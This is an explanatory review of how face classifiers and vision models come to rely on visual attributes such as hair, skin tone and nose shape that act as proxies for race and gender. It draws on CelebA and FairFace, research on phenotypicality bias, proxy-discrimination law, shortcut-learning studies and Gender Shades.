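# Which facial attributes vision models rely on, and how those attributes carry social bias

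## Face classifiers, visual attributes and social categories

A face classifier is a model that takes a picture of a face and outputs a label, such as "female" or "smiling", or a score. Companies use face classifiers for access control, customer service and targeted advertising, and social scientists use them to estimate who appears in large photo collections. Vision-language models, which learn from both images and text and include chatbots that accept pictures, can make many of the same judgements, although nobody built them for that purpose.

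Face classifiers can treat people differently by social category, such as race, gender or age group, even when nobody has given them the category. They can do this by responding to visual attributes, which are visible, nameable properties of a person such as a beard, long hair, lipstick or dark skin. Many of these attributes are more common in one group than in another, so a model that responds to them will also treat the groups differently. An attribute that stands in for a category in this way is called a proxy. Explaining a biased output requires finding out which attributes change it, and by how much.

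### From a photograph to a score

A vision model receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, each of which means little alone. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical way to get from these numbers to facial attributes. One neural network finds the head and shoulders, a second narrows the search to the face, and a third turns the face into a description that simple classifiers use to predict attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat". The second network takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers.

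A network's layers combine neighbouring pixels into edges and patches, then combine those into larger patterns. They end in the embedding, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixel values. Similar faces tend to get similar embeddings. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) compared collections of faces using an off-the-shelf network that produces 128 numbers per face.

The last step is small. In the simplest design the model multiplies each embedding number *z* by a coefficient *w* that it learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

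*s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A sum of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent. The program usually outputs "smiling" when the probability is higher and "not smiling" when it is lower.

Each coefficient applies to a position in the embedding, which need not correspond to an attribute such as a beard or a nose, so the coefficients don't show how much each attribute counts. Some positions do come close to a nameable attribute, but researchers have to look for them. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained a network only to tell about eight thousand celebrities apart, then averaged the faces to which a given unit responded strongly, moderately and weakly. The average face shifted from one gender to the other for one unit, and from one race to another for a second. After further training on attribute labels, the best tenth of the units for an attribute gave 90 per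 cent of the full performance on it.

### CelebA and FairFace

Face classifiers learn from pictures that people have labelled. One of the two collections used throughout this research is CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues released along with their networks. It holds 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities. Each photograph has forty yes-or-no labels, including "eyeglasses", "pointy nose", "heavy makeup", "attractive" and "male". A professional labelling company supplied the labels, but the paper doesn't explain how the company's staff decided which ones applied.

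In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA faces. The two disagreed 3 times on eyeglasses and 23 times on "male", but 377 times on "attractive", 490 times on "pointy nose" and 512 times on "high cheekbones", about as often as would be expected by chance. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95 per cent agreement. Some of those 12 are still poorly labelled in CelebA itself. The annotators judged that 43 per cent of 500 faces labelled as bald in CelebA were not bald. *MAAD-Face* (2020), which introduced another large collection of labelled faces, estimates that about 85 per cent of CelebA's labels are correct overall.

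CelebA's labels are reliable for hats and glasses, but not for the shape of the nose, the cheekbones or the outline of the face. A researcher who sorts CelebA by "pointy nose" may get two groups of faces whose noses hardly differ. Even if a model relied heavily on nose shape, comparing these groups might not reveal it. A finding of "no effect" for bone structure on CelebA is therefore much weaker evidence than the same finding for eyeglasses.

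CelebA has no race labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to provide a dataset with race labels and to offset the mostly White faces of earlier collections. It has 108,501 photographs, most of them from Flickr, in seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the picture if those three also differed. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every picture where the model's prediction differed from the label.

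The race and gender labels in these collections record how annotators perceived the people in the photographs, who were not asked how they identify. A model that classifies race correctly on FairFace has therefore matched the annotators' judgments. The rule for discarding pictures also removes faces on which annotators disagreed, and those are probably the faces for which it matters most whether a model relies on skin, hair or eye shape.

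Some earlier collections use skin colour in place of race. Kärkkäinen and Joo decided against this because skin colour changes with lighting and over time, and in their measurements it could not separate East Asian from White faces. They also showed that a gender classifier's accuracy depends on the collection used to train it. On photographs from new sources, a classifier trained on CelebA was right for 94 per cent of East Asian women but only 65 per cent of East Asian men. The same design trained on FairFace was right for 94 per cent of the women and 87 per cent of the men.

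### Selection, bundling and weighting

When a classifier labels a photograph "female", we can ask which attributes it used (selection), which it used jointly (bundling), and how much each one counted (weighting). An attribute is diagnostic for a model if its presence changes the output. An attribute bundle is a set of attributes that together change the output, even if each alone changes it little. An attribute's weight is how much the output changes when that attribute changes and the others stay fixed.

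Whether a model seems to respond to attributes separately or only in combination depends partly on whether one reads its sum, its probability or its label. Suppose a classifier gives a short-haired face without make-up a sum of *s* = −3, which makes the probability of "female" about 5 per cent. Long hair adds 1.5 to the sum, and lipstick adds another 1.5. Either change alone raises the probability to 18 per cent, and the label stays "male". Both together raise it to 50 per cent, the threshold between the two labels. An investigator who made one change at a time and looked only at the label would conclude that neither attribute matters, while one who looked at *s* would find two equal weights that add together. A reported weight therefore means little unless one knows which of the three outputs it describes.

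Attributes can also be bundled more strongly. For example, lipstick can affect a classifier's output only when the hair is long, and no change of scale removes that dependence. Correlations between attributes make it even harder to tell how a classifier uses each one. In the network of Liu, Luo and colleagues, the coefficients for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" were so similar that a clustering program put the two attributes in one group.

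The usual fairness check, which compares a model's accuracy between social groups, can miss bias tied to facial attributes. Suppose a smile detector is tested on 1,000 smiling women and 1,000 smiling men and detects 900 smiles in each group, so its accuracy is equal by gender. If 200 people in each group have broad noses, the detector might find 140 of their smiles and 760 of the other 800. Its success rate would then be 70 per cent for people with broad noses and 95 per cent for everybody else. The same could happen with a hairstyle. If 60 per cent of one racial group and 10 per cent of another have broad noses, the detector will find 80 per cent of smiles in the first group and 92.5 per cent in the second, even though it has no information about race. *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025)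 reports gaps of this kind in an ordinary classifier of "attractive" faces. The share of positive cases it recognised differed between faces with and without a given attribute by 17 percentage points, on average over five facial attributes.

The 25-point gap in error rate between people with broad noses and everyone else is an error effect, the change in a classifier's error rate associated with an attribute. It does not measure how much the classifier relies on nose shape. Perhaps the broad-nosed people in the test set were photographed in worse light, and narrowing their noses in the images would change nothing. Conversely, lipstick can strongly raise a "female" score but cause hardly any errors if nearly everyone who wears it in the test set is a woman.

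### Phenotypicality bias in people

Human judgement has the same structure. Psychologists speak of racial phenotypicality bias: within one racial group, people whose features look more typical of the group meet with worse treatment. (Most of the research concerns Black Americans, and "Afrocentric" is its usual word for features that raters consider typical of them.)

The best-known case is *The Influence of Afrocentric Facial Features in Criminal Sentencing* (Blair, Judd and Chapleau, 2004), which used prison records to compare the sentences of a random sample of inmates. Black and White inmates with equivalent criminal histories had received roughly equal sentences. But within each race, inmates with more Afrocentric features had received harsher sentences. *Race Signaling Features* (Ma, Koltai and colleagues, 2018) puts the difference at seven to eight months between inmates one standard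 deviation below the average in such features and those one standard deviation above it. Prison records cannot show what the judges were looking at, and something else correlated with appearance may account for part of the gap.

According to Ma and colleagues' review, participants told to avoid using race did so, in that their average ratings of Black and White faces no longer differed, but they kept using Afrocentric features even when explicitly told not to. In *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021) ran four studies with 2,552 White Americans and found an implicit preference for straight hair over the curly hair typical of Black Americans. The preference was measured by how quickly people pair pictures and words. Attitudes to race as such did not account for it, and it predicted what participants thought of a real lawsuit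 over discrimination against such hair.

Keith Maddox and Jennifer Perry report that darker-skinned Black people fare worse in hiring and school suspensions, and that police more often misidentify men with stereotypically Black faces, in a review summarised by FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies. They warn that most of the studies concern Black men. The evidence on eyewitnesses is now mixed. *What's in a face?* (Kleider-Offutt, Meacham and colleagues, 2021) cites work on wrongly imprisoned Black men, in which raters judged those misidentified by a witness to look more stereotypically Black than those wrongly convicted for other reasons. But *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers* (2024) attributes the additional identifications of Black suspects to line-ups in which the suspect looks unlike the fillers (the innocent people who stand beside him), not to phenotypic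 bias.

### How people weigh skin tone against face shape

*Shining a Light on Race* (Brooks, Sturman and Gwinn, 2020) found that making a face look darker did not make it look more typically Black, even though people tend to name skin when researchers ask what makes a face look Black or White. The study used an illusion in which a face looks darker among White faces than among Black ones. It showed 32 mostly White students computer-made heads under common lighting. For a face halfway between Black and White, the surrounding White faces made the skin look about 8 points darker on a 100-point scale, yet the students rated the face 7.5 points *more* typically White. The 8-point shift is small, however, and observers might well respond to a larger one.

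The cues people use to judge racial typicality also depend on who is judging. Strom, Zebrowitz and colleagues (2012), in *Skin and Bones*, had 39 White American, 26 Black American and 48 Korean students rate how racially typical 180 faces looked, and measured distances such as nose width and lip thickness on each photograph. They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings the distances and skin tone each explained after controlling for the other. For the African appearance of Black faces, the distances explained a further 32 per cent of the variation among White raters, and skin tone explained none. Among Black raters, the distances explained 19 per cent and skin tone 40. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of face shape, because many measurements can fit sixty faces by chance more easily than a single skin rating can, and because raters were told to concentrate on features.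 Neither problem explains why Black and White raters differed so much.

The importance of each feature also depends on the race of the face being judged. Ma and colleagues used seventeen physical measurements of the faces in more than 600 photographs to predict 355 people's ratings of how typical each face looked of its race. For Black faces, the darkness of the skin was the most important predictor, followed by the breadth of the nose. For Asian faces, measurements of the eyes and eyelids were the most important, and skin ranked seventh. In *Predominance of eyes and surface information for face race categorization*, Bülthoff, Jung and colleagues (2021) got a compatible result by swapping one feature at a time between Asian and Caucasian faces and asking German and Korean participants to classify the altered faces by race. Swapping the eyes or the surface texture of the skin changed the perceived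 race, while the outline, nose and mouth had much less effect.

Which attributes matter also depends on what the observer is asked to judge. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues generated 27 versions of one face, with every combination of three nose widths, three degrees of lip fullness and three levels of skin reflectance, and showed them to 341 students for half a second at a time. A wide nose raised ratings of both Black stereotypicality and threat. Full lips made the face look more stereotypically Black, while thin lips made it look more threatening. Unlike Strom and colleagues, they found that the rater's race made no difference. Skin colour also affects some judgements and not others. In *Effects of facial skin pigmentation on social judgments in a Mexican population* (2023), lightening the faces of Me'Phaa people, an Indigenous group in Mexico, made them look more attractive, healthier and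 more trustworthy to raters, but did not change how dominant they looked.

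## How a classifier can encode a social category without being given its label

### Bias with no stored rule

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), shows how a program can be biased against a group without containing any rule about it. She uses k-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest learning programs. The program stores examples that people have labelled, each as a point in a space whose axes are measurements. To label a new case, it finds the *k* nearest stored points and outputs the label that most of them have. Johnson's first example sorts skis from snowboards by length and width. With *k* set to five, the program labels a new object a snowboard if its nearest neighbours are four snowboards and one ski.

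Johnson then swaps the objects for people, with age as the only measurement, and has the program predict who is good with computers. If most of the older people among the stored examples are labeled "bad with computers", a new older person will usually be closest to those examples and get the same label. The program behaves as if it contained a rule that old people are bad with computers, but its code contains only an instruction to compute distances. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit". It lies in how the stored examples are distributed.

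Careless sampling or labelling can skew the examples. A programmer might collect them in a library on a day when teenagers are teaching care home residents to use social media, or the person labelling them might share the stereotype. Better sampling and labelling would fix this. But the pattern may also exist in the population, perhaps because of past discrimination, in which case even a careful random sample will contain it. Face datasets have these problems too, including mostly White faces in the early ones and subjective labels such as "attractive".

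Johnson thinks human bias can work the same way. Someone who rushes to help an elderly colleague join a video call may sincerely deny believing that old people are bad with computers. They may be relying only on memories of similar people and a habit of judging by resemblance, without holding that belief even unconsciously.

### The Proxy Problem

If the programmer now replaces age with trust in Fox News, whose median viewer is 65, the people stay in roughly the same order and the program gives them roughly the same labels. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. A learning program searches for whatever predicts the label. If a social category predicts the label and some attribute closely tracks the category, that attribute will usually predict the label too, and a filter that blocks only the category leaves the attribute in place. This can also happen in people, which may be why participants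 in the experiments on phenotypicality bias could stop using race but continue using Afrocentric features.

Removing race from the input is even harder for a face classifier than for a model that reads loan applications. Someone can delete the race field from a loan application, but a photograph has no such field, and a photograph that shows a smile also shows skin, hair and make-up.

Johnson argues that the more proxies a decision-maker gives up, the less accurate the decisions are likely to be. Her example is a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and judges candidates by their publications. She cites figures showing that women make up about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16 per cent of published papers, so publications are a proxy for gender. If the committee ignores publications, it loses information that it considers relevant to the job.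 Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

How much this loss of accuracy matters depends on what "accurate" means. Johnson concedes in a footnote that the usual measures of academic success may have inequality built into them. The point is stronger for faces, because accuracy at predicting "attractive" on CelebA is agreement with a labelling company's staff. The loss can also disappear in a new setting, since an attribute that tracks the label in the training pictures may not track it elsewhere, and a classifier that ignores the attribute will then do better. Johnson's claim is safest where the proxy carries information about what is being predicted and will continue to do so.

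She suggests changing the examples as a partial remedy. A program that learns what a president looks like from past candidates will count feminine dress against a candidate, but if many of the presidents in its examples wore it, the dress would no longer predict anything. A referee suggested to her that the program be given the category openly, rather than having information filtered out, so that it can offset the effect of the proxies.

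### Which attributes count as proxies

Almost every visible attribute is at least slightly more common in one group than in another, so this argument would make almost every attribute a proxy, and calling something a proxy may no longer seem to identify anything objectionable. Johnson accepts this broad notion of a proxy. She writes that a program that recognises dogs uses pixel values as a proxy for shape and shape as a proxy for being a dog. She treats the notion as a first analysis and leaves the question of what makes proxy discrimination distinctive to other work.

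In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, the legal scholar Fanna Gamal (2026) shows that American courts are inconsistent about when a trait counts as a proxy for race. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race by letting only descendants of the islands' inhabitants of 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The Court held this even though the rule allowed a White person with one sixty-fourth of such ancestry to vote and excluded a Polynesian whose ancestors had all lived elsewhere in 1778. Justice Clarence Thomas, by contrast, later considered laws that protected "freedmen" after the Civil War race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been enslaved. In *Williams v. Dart*, an appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies for race in Chicago but left the question open for pending criminal charges, which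 also differ by race.

The case closest to facial attributes is *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, in which a company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman after she refused to cut off her locs. The appeals court found no racial discrimination, reasoning that a hairstyle is not an immutable trait, though it suggested that the law might protect hair texture. By that test, a classifier that penalizes tightly curled hair uses a racial proxy, but one that penalizes locs does not, even if both harm the same people.

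Other definitions depend on names or intentions. Facebook said it did not collect race directly, but it once let housing advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", which its algorithms inferred from online behaviour. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, its owner Meta agreed to drop targeting options "semantically or conceptually related to" protected groups. Gamal objects that the algorithms can still assemble such groups under neutral names. The definition in the Justice Department's July 2025 guidance, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, covers only organisations that "intentionally" use neutral criteria as substitutes for race or sex. The guidance is not binding, as Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) notes. Its definition would seem to exclude a classifier that came to rely on hair texture without anybody intending it.

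Academic definitions of a proxy also differ in whether they rely on statistical dependence, causal effect or intention, according to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022). The most useful definitions for examining a trained model combine correlation with causal effect. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* counts a component of a model as a proxy if it correlates closely with the protected attribute and causally influences the model's output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) derives two similar tests, proxy capacity and proxy use, from European Union law.

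This answers much of the objection. Beards may be more common in one group than another, but a classifier whose output stays the same when the beard disappears does not use beards as a proxy. No formula settles how close the correlation must be, and Gamal is right that whoever sets the threshold makes a moral and political choice.

Gamal also sees a more basic problem, which affects a proposal by some economists to train a model with race included, so that the other inputs don't absorb its effect, and then give everybody the same average value for race when the model makes predictions. This assumes that race is separate from its proxies. But American courts in the nineteenth century used features such as hair texture and nose shape as the grounds for assigning race, so these features did not merely correlate with it. Much the same is true of the race labels in FairFace, which crowd workers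 had to assign by looking at skin, eyes and hair. Removing everything in a picture that correlates with the label would therefore remove a good part of the face.

### Nine weak attributes

Searching for proxies one attribute at a time can also miss important ones. Gamal cites work by the legal scholar Talia Gillis showing that a combination of unremarkable inputs can reveal race better than a single obvious input such as a postcode.

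Take two groups of equal size, A and B, and nine attributes. Each attribute occurs in 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and within each group the attributes occur independently of one another. Guessing "A" whenever one particular attribute is present gives the right group 70 per cent of the time. Now guess "A" whenever at least five of the nine are present. For a member of group A, the chance of a correct guess is the sum of the chances of having exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine attributes:

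P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), for *k* = 5 to 9, which is about 0.901

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attributes out of nine. The chance is the same for group B, so nine weak clues identify the group 90 per cent of the time. Deleting some of them does less than one might hope, if a coin flip settles ties:

| Attributes left | Group identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90.1% |
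| 8 | 87.4% |
| 7 | 87.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

A rule that banned every attribute able to identify the group more than 80 per cent of the time would ban nothing here, even though the count of attributes identifies the group well over 80 per cent of the time. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) addresses this by breaking a program down into intermediate computations and looking for proxies among those as well as among the inputs. The count would be an intermediate computation in this example. In a face classifier, an intermediate computation might be a position in the embedding or a partial sum of several positions.

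The classifier can learn this count without the group labels. Suppose it has to predict which people look "professional", and the annotators gave that label to 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, choosing at random within each group. A person with any given attribute then has a 62 per cent chance of the label and a person without it 38 per cent, so training will give all nine attributes a positive weight. The best available rule is again to output "professional" when at least five are present. It gives the label to 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, a wider gap than the annotators' own, and agrees with the annotators 74 per cent of the time. Deleting one attribute narrows the gap from 80 percentage points to 75 and lowers the agreement to 72 per cent. Deleting all nine closes the gap and leaves the classifier guessing at random. This is a small example of Johnson's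 trade-off, but nobody should object to losing accuracy here, because the lost accuracy was only agreement with a prejudice.

Real attributes add less than these nine. People who wear lipstick are more likely to wear mascara as well, so somebody who has seen the lipstick learns little from the mascara. Suppose the nine attributes come in three sets of three, and the members of a set always occur together. Nine attributes then carry only as much information as three, and the majority rule identifies the group 78 per cent of the time. More generally, if *r* is the average correlation between pairs of attributes within a group, counting *n* attributes separates the groups about as well as counting

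*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. In the three sets *r* is 0.25, which gives three. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited supply of attributes would never be worth more than four independent ones.

Attributes can be redundant as clues to group membership if they correlate within each group. Across the whole population, they correlate simply because each is associated with group membership, and that correlation does not make them redundant.

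Overlap between attributes weakens them as clues but makes deleting one even less effective. If an engineer removes one attribute from one of the three sets, the majority rule still identifies the group 78 per cent of the time, because the other two attributes in the set carry the same information. An auditor who deletes lipstick and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the classifier ignored make-up.

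### Predictivity and availability

Attributes in a photograph are not interchangeable, as the nine were by design, so something must determine which ones a network uses and how heavily. Even the nearest-neighbour program depends on more than how well a measurement predicts the label. If someone enters the lengths of skis in millimetres and their widths in metres, the differences in length are numerically much larger than the differences in width, and the program sorts almost entirely by length.

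*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the influence of a feature's predictivity from that of its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the paper's experiments, a shortcut is a feature that is easier to extract than the core feature but predicts the label less well.

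The researchers built artificial data in which they could set how well each feature predicted the label and how available it was to the network. Each example had a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it less often or, in some tests, equally often. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over a list of 100 input values and added the two lists together. A larger factor made a feature more available. They trained networks on 3,200 such examples and tested them on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers to see which number the networks' decisions followed. Because some use of a predictive shortcut is rational, they subtracted a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the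 shortcut from the network's. The result, called the shortcut bias, is zero for a network that relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does, and it can reach one.

The networks relied more on the feature with the larger amplification when both features predicted the label equally well. With a large enough difference in amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was the worse predictor. One of Hermann and colleagues' example networks had a bias of 0.53.

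Shortcut bias also depended on the network's design. Linear networks, whose layers together compute a single weighted sum of the inputs, had little of it. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative, was enough to produce the bias. With the data held fixed, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. It also grew when they made the core feature harder to recover by passing it through more layers of random nonlinear transformation than the shortcut.

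They support these results with a mathematical analysis of very wide networks with two layers. Let *a* be the amplification of a feature and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which is larger for a more predictive feature. In the linear network, amplification makes no difference to how sensitive the network is to each feature. In the ReLU network, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 whenever

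*a*₁μ₁ > *a*₂μ₂

so availability can make up for a lack of predictivity. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The weaker feature would overtake the stronger one as soon as its amplification was about 1.24 times as large. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, though. The two sensitivities are identical in the first eight terms of the analysis and differ only in the ninth, and the proof relies on several approximations. The evidence that the effect can be large comes from the experiments, some of which used an amplification ratio of 64.

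Hermann and colleagues found similar results with images. They drew a circle and a square on each image, let the colour of each shape indicate the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. If size works the same way on faces, a classifier will tend to favour hair, skin and background over the width of a nose, regardless of how well they predict the label.

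The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on real photographs from Waterbirds, a dataset in which each kind of bird usually appears on a particular kind of background. As they gradually strengthened this correlation, accuracy rose for birds on their usual background and fell for birds on the other one, by far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour made the network better at recognising birds on the unusual background. Because these changes altered availability directly, they are good evidence that availability contributed to the network's reliance on the background.

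In experiments on CelebA that varied how often attractive faces in the training set were smiling, a network trained to label faces "attractive" also relied on smiles more than their predictivity justified. This result is harder to interpret because annotators often disagree about who is "attractive", so the supposed core feature may hardly be visible in the picture. A network with few other useful cues would rely on smiles even if they were no easier to extract than other features. The labels for blond hair and gender, whose correlation in CelebA is often used to study shortcuts, are more reliable.

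### How training can favour a shortcut

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that even linear models can rely on shortcuts, which matters because the last step of many face classifiers is linear. Their analysis splits what a network can learn into separate patterns, each with a number called an eigenvalue that governs how strongly training favours it. When some combinations of features are much more common than others in the training data, as in a collection of faces where nearly everyone with a certain hairstyle is a woman, the shortcut gets one of the larger eigenvalues and continues to have a large influence on the output after training. This does not contradict the earlier theorem of Hermann and colleagues, which might suggest that linear models are safe but concerns amplification, not unequal numbers of examples. Lim and colleagues report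 the same properties in experiments with a ReLU network and ResNet-18.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network to separate handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and colour matched the correct group in 90 per cent of the pictures. Colour accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in the pixels and the digit class for 17 per cent. The network learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digits only later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened its reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the answer.

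To explain whether a network learns the core feature or the shortcut, Li and colleagues model each training picture as a player in a game. Each picture can push the network towards either feature, and whichever push reduces the error more becomes more common in the next round. Under their assumptions, a network that computes each update from all the training pictures ends up relying on the shortcut, while one that uses small random batches ends up relying on the core feature, because the randomness lets it move away from the shortcut it learned first. In their simulations, a network that relies heavily on the shortcut early on may never switch to the core feature.

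The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut. The evidence is a single small network in which three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer carried the digit class and one carried the colour. Small batches raised test accuracy from 97.1 to 98.1 per cent, but the test pictures had the same link between colour and answer as the training pictures, so this small gain is weak evidence that the network relied less on the shortcut. Image classifiers usually train on small batches and still learn shortcuts.

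Li and colleagues also prove that any classifier that makes some mistakes has a shortcut. Their proof treats the classifier's own output as a feature. Like the broadest definition of a proxy, this guarantees that something will always qualify, but it may not be a hairstyle, a background or anything else that a person could name.

### Recoverable information and used information

Researchers often look for a social category inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the category, such as gender, from the model's embedding. If the probe succeeds, the information can be recovered from the embedding, but the original classifier does not necessarily use it.

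Imagine an embedding of only two numbers. The first, *z*₁, measures how far the corners of the mouth turn up, and the second, *z*₂, is high for faces that annotators call female. Compare two smile classifiers that share this embedding:

*s* = 2*z*₁ − 1

*s* = 2*z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂ − 1

Changing *z*₂ shifts the lower classifier's score but not the upper one's. A probe for gender would do equally well in both cases, because it uses only the embedding, not the coefficients the classifier applies to it. Comparing average scores for women and men would not show whether a classifier uses *z*₂ either. If the women in the test photographs smile more, the upper classifier will give them higher scores without using *z*₂. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* makes the corresponding legal point that checking outcomes alone does not establish cause.

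Most research on probes concerns language models, but the reasoning also applies to vision models. Embeddings often contain more information than the output needs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work in which probes recovered information from a language model's internal states that its next-word predictions did not contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing steps. The gender-sensitive unit that Liu, Luo and colleagues found in their celebrity-recognition network is probably an example in vision. It shows that information about gender was present, but not how much a later classifier of smiles or hats would depend on it.

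*Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes the warning that a complex probe may learn features that the network never uses. Many researchers therefore prefer probes that compute a single weighted sum. But a simple probe can miss information that the embedding holds in a more complex form, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues.

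To show that a classifier uses an attribute, researchers have to change the attribute, in the image or inside the network, and see whether the output changes. The Waterbirds experiments did this with backgrounds. Probing can establish at most the first part of the two-part definition of a proxy, capacity. Intervention is needed to establish the second, that the attribute affects the output.

Information that one classifier ignores can still affect a later one, because companies reuse embeddings. A firm may take a network whose smile classifier ignores gender, keep the embedding, and train a new last step on it to predict which applicants its managers would hire. If the managers favoured men, gender predicts the new label. The embedding already contains a number that carries gender and is easy to use, so training only has to give that number a coefficient in the new last step.

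## Studies of existing photographs

The simplest way to look for bias tied to facial attributes is to run an unmodified model on unedited photographs, labeled by attribute, and compare its error rates between groups. This requires only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial products whose makers reveal nothing about the network or its training data. It measures how error rates differ with an attribute, which need not match how much the model relies on that attribute.

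### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. In the two existing test collections they examined, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist classified the skin in each portrait on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

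The table shows the share of each group that got the wrong gender label.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The classifiers labelled 88 to 94 per cent of the faces correctly, but darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the benchmark, accounted for at least 61 per cent of each classifier's errors.

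The Face++ figures are the most informative about the cause, because errors rose with darker skin only among women. If dark skin merely made a face harder to read, errors should have risen among men too. It seems more likely that something in the darker-skinned women's portraits, either their skin or something associated with it, pushed the score towards "male", which would cause errors among women and prevent them among men. The other two classifiers also did worse on darker-skinned men, so this can't fully explain their errors.

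Poor photographs are another possible cause. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, and default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its portraits were consistent and included both darker-skinned people (346) and lighter-skinned people (91). There, Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if the classifier's true error rate for them had also been 24 per cent, it would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of making no errors.

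Differences in photographic quality between countries therefore don't explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that skin tone may not be the cause either, since darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Experiments in the next section vary one such candidate, hair length, on its own. The products' output also gave little information about how close each decision was. Microsoft and Face++ supplied only a label, while IBM added a confidence score, which was near 1 for lighter-skinned faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

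### Race-related attributes in face recognition

Three years later, *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) replaced racial groups with a list of attributes. It studied face verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program turns each photograph into an embedding and accepts the pair if the embeddings are similar enough.

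An annotator labelled 11,654 people on six attributes with 21 categories: six skin types, two kinds of eyelid (monolid or other), wide or narrow nose, full or small lips, four hair types and five hair colours. The researchers then tested the program on pairs of photographs from the same category, for example two people with monolid eyes. For most categories they drew 20,000 pairs showing the same person and 20,000 showing different people, and kept the 3,000 hardest of each kind, so the accuracy figures are lower than they would be for ordinary pairs.

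A network trained on a racially unbalanced collection had accuracies ranging from 88.3 per cent for monolid eyes to 97.0 per cent for blond hair. Accuracy was about two points lower for wide noses than for narrow ones, and about two points lower for full lips than for small ones. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with skin type. It was 93.8 per cent for type 6, the darkest, which was higher than for types 3 and 4.

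The two darkest skin types stood out more when the researchers instead paired people from different categories, such as someone with wavy hair and someone with full lips. Those skin types and monolid eyes had the highest rates of false matches, in which the program mistakes two people for the same person. The apparent importance of skin type therefore depends on which people are paired.

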